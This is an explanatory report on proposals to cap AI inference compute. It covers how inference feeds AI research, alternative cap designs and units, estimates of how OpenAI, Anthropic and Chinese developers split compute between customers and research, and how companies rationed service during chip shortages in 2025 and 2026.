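# Commercial demand for AI inference and the case against inference caps

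## What inference is and how a cap on it would work

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output such as a chatbot's reply, computer code or a translation. It happens on specialised chips in large data centres, and AI companies use the same kind of chip to build their next models. An inference cap is a limit on how much inference a company or country may do.

The idea of capping inference comes from people who expect AI systems to take over much of AI research and speed it up. An AI research agent is a running model, so a limit on running models would also limit research agents. But paying customers run models too. No government appears to have imposed an inference cap, so arguments about what one would cost and who would oppose it rest on indirect evidence.

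### Training, experiments and inference

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines the model with feedback on its answers. Researchers also run experiments to try out a method, often on a small scale before committing a large training run to it. Once the model is deployed, its weights usually stay fixed while it runs.

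All of this competes for chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides all its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track a finer breakdown that includes pre-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment.

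The distinction between internal and external use matters most for a cap. External inference serves customers (consumers, businesses or developers), while internal inference serves the company itself. Research inference is the part of internal inference that helps build more capable AI. Research compute includes all compute used for training, experiments and research inference.

Suppose an accountant pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks when it expires. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them to a chip with the model's weights in its memory. The work then has two phases, prefill and decode (*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, 2025). In prefill, the chip processes the whole contract. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The chip repeatedly reloads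 the weights and its stored results for the earlier text. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on faster training, that loading speed is the main limit on output.

Suppose an engineer at the company that built the chatbot asks a research agent why an experiment keeps crashing. The agent is a model in a loop. It reads the error log (prefill) and writes a command (decode). Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text. After perhaps a few hundred rounds, the engineer has a corrected program. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), lists finding and fixing bugs among a research engineer's typical tasks, along with monitoring experiments and generating datasets.

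On the chip, both jobs consist of prefill and decode. The agent's job is longer, but its length doesn't show that it is research. A bank's programmer who rents a coding agent to fix a crash in the bank's own software would put almost exactly the same load on the hardware, though the jobs differ in who requested them and what the results are for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware monitoring might distinguish training from other work by detecting changes in a chip's memory, since training keeps changing the model's weights. The report rejects a simpler test, checking the numerical precision of the calculations, as unreliable. Even a perfect memory monitor would only separate training from inference, so it could not show whether the inference was serving an accountant or running a research agent.

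### When a model generates training data

Some inference is part of training. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error. The model receives a batch of problems and writes several attempts at each one, a stage engineers call a rollout. A checker scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch.

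A good part of what the industry calls training is inference. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out that rollouts use the same inference software that serves customers, though their output is used to update the model. Earlier measurements they collected put rollouts at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own smaller test, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. These figures are shares of the time in one kind of training, not of a company's whole compute, and they vary a lot with the length of the answers.

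A developer can also use a finished model to generate training data for its successor, for example by having it write thousands of proofs or programs and keeping the ones that pass a check. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, shows how far this can go, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. DeepMind had copies of a model play 25,000 games against each other. A search procedure ran the model thousands of times to look ahead, which made the play much stronger than the model's play without search. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search directly, so that it could play better with less computation, and repeated the process with the improved version.

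Data generation is therefore inference done for research, and a rule that restricted "training" but exempted "inference" would allow it. Even the customer's identity can be a misleading guide to how the inference is used. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy ideas from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the concern that an outside firm could buy inference, generate training data with it and send the data back to the AI company.

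### From chips to automated researchers

AI companies already use their own best models to help build better ones, and the case for limiting inference starts from this practice. If models come to do most of that work, each automated researcher will be a running copy of a model, so the number a company can run will depend on how much inference compute it has and how much each copy needs.

That number could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the same chips can run copies once training ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the chips used to train a leading model of the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It projected that the number of copies would reach many millions within a few years.

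Better software raises the number again without a single new chip. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes this as

X = ν × Z

where Z is the fixed stock of chips that run automated researchers, ν (nu) is the research work that one unit of compute can do on tasks AI is able to perform, and X is the resulting labour, measured in human researchers. Doubling ν has the same effect as doubling Z. In Tadepalli's comparison, efficiency gains act like population growth among the automated researchers.

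If the AI researchers find the efficiency gains themselves, each gain lets the same chips run more researchers, who can then find the next one faster. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which copies never get smarter but need less compute to run. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before (two, three, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and they keep getting shorter. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling. The second case is a software-driven intelligence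 explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips.

There are good reasons for doubt. The best results may require models to think for a long time, and Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips run only a hundredth as many copies. Running more copies also doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do, and in Tadepalli's model those tasks eventually stall progress unless capability improves too. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, which don't consider whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent one. The experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

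The argument supports treating inference compute as a plausible lever on the speed of AI research, but it doesn't establish that it is the decisive one. Some people in the industry would still value such a lever. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The letter did not specify an inference cap, but a cap is one of several tools that could fit that description.

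### Three designs

A hypothetical company makes the designs easier to compare. Its AI chips have the combined computing power of one million Nvidia H100s, or one million H100-equivalents. Customers use 400,000 of these, research agents and data generation use 100,000, and the remaining 500,000 are used for training and experiments that involve no generated data.

A *broad cap* limits total inference, external and internal combined, but does not limit other training or experiments. If the cap is 300,000, the company has to cut its inference by 200,000, and it can choose where. It could keep all its research agents running, make the whole cut in inference for customers, and move the freed chips into training, which would raise its research compute from 600,000 to 800,000.

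A *research cap* limits research compute but not external inference. With a cap of 400,000 chips, the company has to cut the total compute it uses for training, experiments and research inference by a third. It can still serve all its existing customers, and can use the 200,000 idle chips to serve more.

An *external-inference floor* requires a company to use at least a set share of its compute to serve customers. This restricts research indirectly, by leaving less compute for it. A 60% floor gives the same split as the research cap just described. If the company doubled its chips, though, the research cap would still allow 400,000 for research, while the floor would allow 800,000. At 100%, the floor becomes a pause, as AI Futures Project observes, because any chip without a customer has to sit idle.

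The designs also differ in what an inspector must establish. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector can verify a cap on the chips an actor *owns* by counting them and searching for hidden ones, without knowing what the chips do. All three designs here are harder to verify. A broad cap requires someone to separate inference from everything else. A research cap and a floor require someone to establish what the inference was for, which the hardware alone won't reveal. Chan and colleagues expect that AI companies already track their compute closely, and think the main difficulty is sorting it into categories.

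### What the cap counts

A legislator would also have to choose whether to set the cap in computing operations (single additions or multiplications), chip-hours, spending or tokens. On any given day, each unit can be converted into the others. In an idealised calculation, Baker and colleagues assume a model with 70 billion weights, which needs about 140 billion operations per token, running on an H100 at its theoretical peak and rented for $2 an hour. One chip-hour then costs $2, performs about 7 billion billion operations and produces some 51 million tokens. Real output is a good deal lower, but the conversion works the same way.

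Caps that start out equivalent but use different units come to allow different numbers of tokens as technology improves. The table shows how changing one factor, with the others held fixed, affects the number of tokens each cap allows.

| Cap set in | Model needs half the operations per token | Chip runs twice as fast for the same rent | Rent per chip-hour halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Doubles | No change | No change |
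| Chip-hours | Doubles | Doubles | No change |
| Spending | Doubles | Doubles | Doubles |
| Tokens | No change | No change | No change |

A spending cap loosens fastest. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the number of tokens a dollar buys, at equal quality, doubled about every 3.6 months from late 2021 until early 2025. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about ten times as many tokens after a year. A cap counted in H100-equivalent chip-hours avoids most of the loosening from faster chips, but not from better software.

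A token cap stays constant, so it comes closest to limiting the number of automated researchers. But a token from a huge model counts the same as a token from a tiny one, so a company under a token cap would have a strong incentive to run the largest and most capable model it could. The cap would also most restrict models that reason at length before they answer, which would affect customers as much as researchers.

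A regulator who wants to slow research would therefore have to tighten a cap in operations, chip-hours or dollars regularly to keep it equally restrictive. Rising efficiency helps customers, who get more service each year from a fixed allowance. How much it helps depends on whether their demand grows faster than efficiency does.

That depends partly on how much compute customers use now and how fast the amount is growing. It also depends on what customers, companies and the wider economy would lose if a broad cap held that use down. The people who stand to lose would fight the rule or ask for a carve-out, an exemption for a named use or group of users. If lawmakers exempt customers, it also matters whether a company could later turn the exempted compute to research.

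## What company accounts show about compute used for customers

AI companies know what they pay for chips and roughly how they use them, but they seldom publish how much of their compute serves customers. Outsiders have a few figures from leaked investor documents, share-sale prospectuses and independent estimates, and these show that the share varies a lot from company to company. People often say that serving customers takes most AI compute and that its share keeps growing. If so, a broad cap would fall mainly on customers, and research would be a fairly small part of what it restricted.

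The number to look for is the customers' share, meaning external inference as a percentage of external inference and research compute combined.

### OpenAI moved towards an even split

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. OpenAI owned very few chips that year and rented computing power from cloud companies, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used. Epoch relied on press reports about documents OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research.

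OpenAI amortised its research cost over "multiple years", so its 2024 accounts showed only part of it. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. That brings training and research to about $5 billion, against roughly $2 billion for inference, so the customers' share of the total is about 26%. The assumption does not matter much, since the share would be 31% without the doubling and 23% with a three-year schedule.

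Epoch warns against treating these numbers as completely reliable, partly because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. It checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Spending $1.8 billion to serve customers would leave a margin of about 50%, which Epoch considers plausible.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion research bill went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generated training data and models that OpenAI never released.

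In 2025, OpenAI's compute was divided roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which again relies on reported figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion, up from $6.8 billion the year before. An even split would put spending on each at about $8 billion. On these numbers, spending on inference more than quadrupled in a year, while spending on research and training grew by about 60%.

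This is the best evidence for the claim, at least for the word "growing", but it covers only one company and one pair of years, and the share reaches half, not a majority. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 don't settle the matter either, because its payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, could have bought either kind of compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays the headline figures from press reports, which give revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but there is no comparable split for that year.

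### What Anthropic's 2025 figures rest on

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so serving customers took 40% of the total. The $4.1 billion comes from a press report of what Anthropic spent on training its models. Epoch derived the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Direct costs were therefore 60% of Anthropic's revenue of about $4.5 billion, and Epoch treated all of them as inference compute.

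A small error in the margin would still leave the customers' share below half. The share would be 43% at a margin of 30%, and 35% at a margin of 50%. Only a much larger error, or a different definition of training costs, would give customers a majority. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because it had to rely on second-hand reports of the accounts.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide firmer figures because both had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of that year. Serving customers therefore accounted for 21% of compute spending at MiniMax and about 5% at Z.ai. Neither is a good guide to a company with a billion users. Many of their models are also open-weight,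 meaning anyone can download and run them, and inference on someone else's chips does not appear in the developer's accounts.

### The prospectus of October 2026

The newest figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, a document the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and a "compute and infrastructure expense" of $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

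The expense includes research as well as the cost of serving customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, notes that the expense can't be used to work out a gross margin because it covers more than serving customer requests. The label also covers infrastructure, so some of the money may not have bought time on AI chips. The expense is easy to mistake for the cost of serving customers because Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes it as the data centre capacity that runs Anthropic's models, and Anthropic divides its revenue by it to get a ratio it calls "compute efficiency".

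*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's first-half compute bill was for customers, and reports that most of it went to research and development. The split is less certain than the total, which Anthropic recorded as an expense, because it depends on how shared capacity is divided between uses, and a different method could change it. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong for customer use to have made up most of the bill.

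If less than a third of the $8.945 billion went on compute for customers, Anthropic would have spent less than $3 billion on it, or at most 18 cents for each dollar of revenue. Epoch's figures for 2025 imply 60 cents. Perhaps Anthropic came to earn more than three times as much from each dollar of serving compute, through better prices, more efficient software and fuller use of its chips. Or the two estimates may differ in what they count as compute for customers and compute for research. In that case, the apparent fall in the customers' share, from 40% to less than a third, may be partly an accounting effect.

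The prospectus allows a rough check on Epoch's total for 2025, though not on how Epoch divided it. Sacra gives the expense for the first nine months of that year as $4.381 billion. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.04 billion, and Tully reports that Anthropic then collected a little under 70 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure, which implies an expense of about $3 billion. The total for the year is therefore about $7.4 billion, compared with Epoch's estimate of $6.8 billion. Epoch's figure is reasonably close for an estimate based on press reports, and the broader label might explain the gap.

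| Company and period | External inference | Research compute | Customers' share | Where the split comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 26% | Reports of investor documents, partly projected |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% | Reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | Reported training cost and gross margin |
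| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Under $3 billion | Most of $8.945 billion | Under a third | Estimated split of the prospectus figure |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% | Published accounts |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% | Published accounts |

Customers' share of Anthropic's compute may since have changed. The company amended its prospectus on 2 November to add the third quarter, when its compute expense was $9.863 billion, more than in the whole of the first half. If most of the new capacity went to customers, their share would now be well above a third, but the total expense doesn't show how the capacity was divided. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. That percentage compares the whole compute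 bill, including research, with sales, so it doesn't show the customers' share either.

Paid demand has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But revenue is a poor guide to compute. Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its entire compute bill was less than four times as large. Revenue can also understate growth in usage when prices fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so usage grew faster than sales.

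Research budgets have been growing along with sales. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. At that pace, a company can serve far more customers each year while using a smaller fraction of its chips for them.

### The 19% example

A much lower figure, 19% of compute for serving customers, has circulated since November 2026. It comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and illustrates the idea with a sample disclosure. In the sample, research on capabilities takes 64%, classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, research that does little for capabilities takes 4%, and 7% sits idle.

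Larsen and Dean label the disclosure an example, meant to show the form that a company's report would take. Its figures are not measurements of any company, so the 19% is not evidence that customers use little compute.

The example is still a fair sketch of a research-heavy developer, though not of the whole frontier. It has categories that company accounts lack, so they need regrouping before the two can be compared. Misuse classifiers run because customers use the models, so their compute can be counted as serving customers. Idle chips can be left out because they serve no one, even though the company pays for them. With these changes, customers take about a quarter of the compute in use. That is close to OpenAI's share in 2024 and compatible with the estimate for Anthropic in early 2026, but only about half of OpenAI's share in 2025.

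### Why the same chips can give different shares

Some of the disagreement comes from what each company's accounts include. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot and sells access to them through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft pays for that compute, so it doesn't appear in OpenAI's bill. Even if Microsoft had spent as much on it in 2024 as OpenAI spent on its own inference, which Epoch thinks unlikely, the customers' share would still have been under half, at 42%.

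Whether customers took a majority of compute in 2025 could depend on whether we count only OpenAI's own fleet or also Microsoft's inference on OpenAI models. Epoch's documentation puts that inference at up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute and gave 50 to customers, adding 25 units at Microsoft would bring the customers' share to 75 out of 125, or 60%. A regulator who wants to know how much compute OpenAI could use for research should probably leave Microsoft's chips out, since OpenAI may have no control over them.

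Anthropic accounts for such arrangements differently. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Epoch estimates that this partner-hosted use made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic's accounts already include this compute, so adding it separately would count it twice. Comparing the two companies' raw figures makes OpenAI appear to use less of its compute for customers than it would under Anthropic's rules.

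Free users complicate estimates based on revenue or margins because they use chips but pay nothing. Epoch's method for Anthropic works only if the company includes the cost of serving free users in the direct costs behind its gross margin. If a company counted free chat as a marketing expense instead, it would report a higher margin, and the method would underestimate the compute it uses for customers. The potential error is larger for OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, than for Anthropic, which earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI is less exposed to this problem because it started from reported spending on inference rather than a margin.

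The most consequential mistake is to treat all inference as customer use. Much research compute is also inference, including rollouts and research agents. Denain and Wu count the cost of generating training data as research spending. Larsen and Dean's scheme has a category for internal inference, which includes rollouts, evaluations and the company's own coding agents.

If a company uses a third of its compute for customers and two thirds for research, and a third of the research compute is inference, then inference accounts for about 56% of its total compute. Most of the company's compute goes to inference, even though only a third goes to customers. Some versions of the common claim that most compute goes to inference probably treat the two as the same.

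Some inference both serves customers and contributes to training. For example, a customer may ask for a piece of code, and the company may later train on the exchange. Larsen and Dean put this overlap in a separate category, which holds 2% in their example, but ordinary accounts don't show it.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of chip use, because some chips cost more per hour than others. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. If a company spends equal amounts on customers and research but pays 50% more per chip-hour for the customers' chips, customers account for half the spending but only 40% of the chip-hours. If the more expensive chips go to research instead, spending understates the customers' share. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which case applies to it.

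Chip-hours don't translate directly into operations performed. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, because it involves so much inference. Inference for customers also runs at low efficiency. If it ran at half the efficiency of a company's research and used half the chip-hours, it would account for a third of the operations. Experiments waste a lot of chip time through failed jobs and waits between runs, so the true gap between the share of chip-hours and the share of operations may be smaller. A regulator who set limits in operations would still find a different split between customers and research from one who set them in dollars.

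### One laboratory and all AI chips

The figures so far cover individual developers, but the claim is usually about all "AI compute", and the leading laboratories use only part of that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

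Epoch's later estimates for the other leading laboratories are 1.58 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. With OpenAI, the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's operating compute assuming the shorter delay and 51% assuming the longer one. Epoch's judgement that they probably had less than half is therefore reasonable but not certain. The individual figures are also uncertain. For example, DeepMind's could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

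Epoch estimates Google's and Meta's total capacity but does not say how much of it serves customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of that half may still go to research, because Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic, which may use the rented chips to train its next model. A research cap would depend on that research use, even though Google counts Anthropic as a customer.

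Google splits the other half between DeepMind and older uses of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose what to show each user. At Meta, outside analysts thought recommenders used about half of the compute in mid-2025, before the company shifted heavily towards frontier AI. Ranking posts and advertisements is also inference, and it serves consumers and businesses, so a broad cap that counted every AI chip would apply to an Instagram feed as well as to a chatbot. Microsoft's own AI development is even harder to classify, and Epoch says it knows little about the scale of that work.

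Outside the big companies, AI chips also run open-weight models, image and video generators, and software for biology and robotics. Much of this is probably inference for customers, though each of these fields also involves training models. No one seems to have measured the overall split, but a rough calculation shows what it would take for customers to use most of the world's AI compute. Suppose the five laboratories use 40% of that compute and give customers 40% of their share, which is 16% of the world total. Customers would then need about 57% of everyone else's compute to reach a majority.

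That is quite believable, given the size of the recommender business, and it would make the claim true of the industry as a whole but false of most developers whose accounts are public. Frontier laboratories' share of total compute is also growing. OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their compute faster than the world did in 2025, so their choices will affect future averages more.

### For whom the claim holds

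Among the developers, OpenAI comes closest to fitting the claim that most compute serves customers. Customers' share of its compute rose sharply between 2024 and 2025 to about half, and was probably a majority if Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models is counted. The claim does not fit Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when customers accounted for less than a third of its compute bill by the available estimate. It does not fit MiniMax or Z.ai either. There is not enough information to judge Google DeepMind or Meta's laboratory.

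Customers are using more compute in absolute terms at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a broad cap frozen at last year's level would hurt them, even at a company that gave them only a third of its chips. But a low custom
share changes how the designs compare. At a company divided like Anthropic, a research cap would apply to most of the compute, and a 60% floor on external inference would force the company to nearly double customers' share. At OpenAI, on the 2025 figures, the same floor would require raising that share by about ten percentage points.

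## What AI companies cut when compute runs short

Company accounts show how much compute goes to customers, but not what a company would cut if it had too little for both customers and research. Chip shortages forced several companies to make that choice in 2025 and 2026. These shortages are rough natural experiments, since no researcher arranged them, and they are the closest recorded equivalent to a binding cap.

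The AI developers usually reduced service first for customers who paid little or nothing. Only one of the four episodes below clearly involved taking chips away from research.

### OpenAI's image launch, March 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and people used it to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Users made 700 million images in the first week, and a million people signed up in one hour on the sixth day, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter.

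OpenAI got more traffic than it expected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting," referring to the chips that run the models, and announced temporary limits on image generation (Fortune, 2025). Free users had to wait for the feature, and Altman promised them three images a day. OpenAI's engineers also let the service slow down rather than deny people access.

Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"* that Altman later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also borrowed compute from its research division and delayed other features. Okemwa doesn't say how many chips were involved. OpenAI probably returned the compute quickly, since it went back to its normal limits soon after the peak. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer will take chips from research when customers arrive faster than it can serve them.

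### Usage limits on Claude, 2025 and 2026

A Claude subscription comes with a usage allowance for each five-hour session. In 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, the company blamed very high demand for Claude Code, its coding agent, as well as subscribers who shared or resold accounts or ran Claude around the clock. Most subscribers to Max 20x, a plan for heavy users, could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of the Sonnet 4 model, but only 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so only someone running more than one session at once could reach the Sonnet limit.

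A sharper shortage followed in early 2026. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, and that Claude became less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. In late March, Anthropic made session allowances run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when it is morning in America and afternoon in Europe. Weekly allowances stayed the same, so people who could work at other hours lost little. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an Anthropic employee estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The change most affected subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, and affected only about 2% of Max 20x subscribers.

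The effect on research is less clear. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It therefore seems to have moved chips from training to customers during peak hours, and may have moved them back at night. But Anthropic did not move enough compute out of research to avoid rationing customers, even though research probably used most of its compute in the first half of 2026.

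The episode ended after about two months because Anthropic got more chips. In May, it rented a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and said the capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic also announced that it was ending the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code and doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits.

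Companies can limit usage for reasons other than scarce compute. OpenAI removed a five-hour cap for some ChatGPT subscribers in the summer of 2026 and restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints. OpenAI may have been short of chips, but it could equally have wanted heavy users to buy a more expensive plan.

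### The end of Sora, March 2026

OpenAI launched Sora, a video-generation app, in September 2025. By the end of the year it had limited free users to six videos a day, again because its GPUs were overloaded, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, the website and the service that let outside developers use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that Sora used a lot of compute when every leading AI company was short of it for research and commercial work.

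When OpenAI closed its Sora video app, it said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to direct compute to coding tools and business customers, so Sora's users lost a product partly for the benefit of other customers. Sora's research team continued its work on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hopes will advance robotics. None of these reports shows that research gained chips from the closure.

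Sora's closure is weaker evidence of the effects of a compute shortage than the image launch, because OpenAI was also changing its strategy. A week earlier, its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Sora had also been popular only briefly, and copyright holders had objected to it. A more profitable product that used as many chips might well have survived.

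### Microsoft's queue for new chips

Microsoft's shortage has lasted longer, and its executives have been unusually open about who gets chips first. In October 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had to fund its own research and that he felt better the day after turning business away, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, explained on the company's earnings call of 28 January 2026 how it prioritizes new GPUs. They go first to Microsoft's own AI products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, whose use is growing quickly, and then to research and product development, including newly hired AI specialists. Azure's outside customers get the remainder.

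Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025, and Hood also said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received every GPU that came online in the previous six months. She gave no upper limit, so the lost growth could be little more than one percentage point or much larger. She was answering an analyst who had asked about heavy spending and disappointing Azure growth, so she had a reason to present the shortfall as a choice.

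Azure kept growing even though it was last in line for capacity. Its revenue rose 43% in the second quarter of 2026, when demand still exceeded capacity (Microsoft, 2026), and 48% in the third (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). When engineers found ways to get more out of existing chips, Azure quickly sold the extra capacity. The shortage mostly kept outside customers from buying as much new capacity as they wanted. Some of those customers, including OpenAI, are AI developers, so limiting Azure's capacity may also slow research at other companies.

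| Episode | Main cause | What the company rationed | Who lost most | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Viral image generator | Images, speed and new features | Free users | Lent chips to customers |
| Anthropic, March to May 2026 | Rapid growth in sales | Session allowances at peak hours | Pro subscribers | Reportedly trained around peak hours |
| OpenAI, late 2025 to March 2026 | Scarce chips and a change of strategy | Free videos, then all of Sora | Sora's users | Sora's research team continued its work |
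| Microsoft, October 2025 onwards | Cloud demand above capacity | New GPUs | Azure customers | Got chips before Azure |

The evidence probably overrepresents customers' losses. Subscribers notice a new limit within hours and complain in public, while a researcher whose experiment has to wait rarely tells a reporter. Without Altman's interview, it would look as if only customers lost out in the image launch.

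### How easily chips can move

Moving chips between customers and research can be very easy or quite hard, depending on the kind of research. If a research agent uses the same model as customers, engineers only need to send its requests to machines that were serving customers. Training a new model on those machines takes more work.

Companies can most easily move chips from serving customers to research when customers are asleep. Suppose the hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents needs all 400,000 of its customer-serving chips at the weekday peak but only 250,000 for eight hours overnight. It could use the other 150,000 for research each night, which would provide as much computing time as 50,000 chips running around the clock. A company with customers in every time zone would have fewer chips to spare.

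Lending chips at night means packing the remaining users onto fewer machines. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how well this works. It models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and answers many users at once in a batch. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, its idealised formula for the time a batch takes, in milliseconds, is roughly

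t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

where B is the number of users. The first term is the time needed to move data through memory, and the second is the time needed for the calculations. Most of the first term is the fixed cost of loading the model's weights, which all users share. Going from 100 users to 800 therefore raises the time only from 919 to 1,269 milliseconds, or 38%. A company with eight racks that each serve 100 users could put everyone on one rack and free the other seven, at the price of somewhat slower replies.

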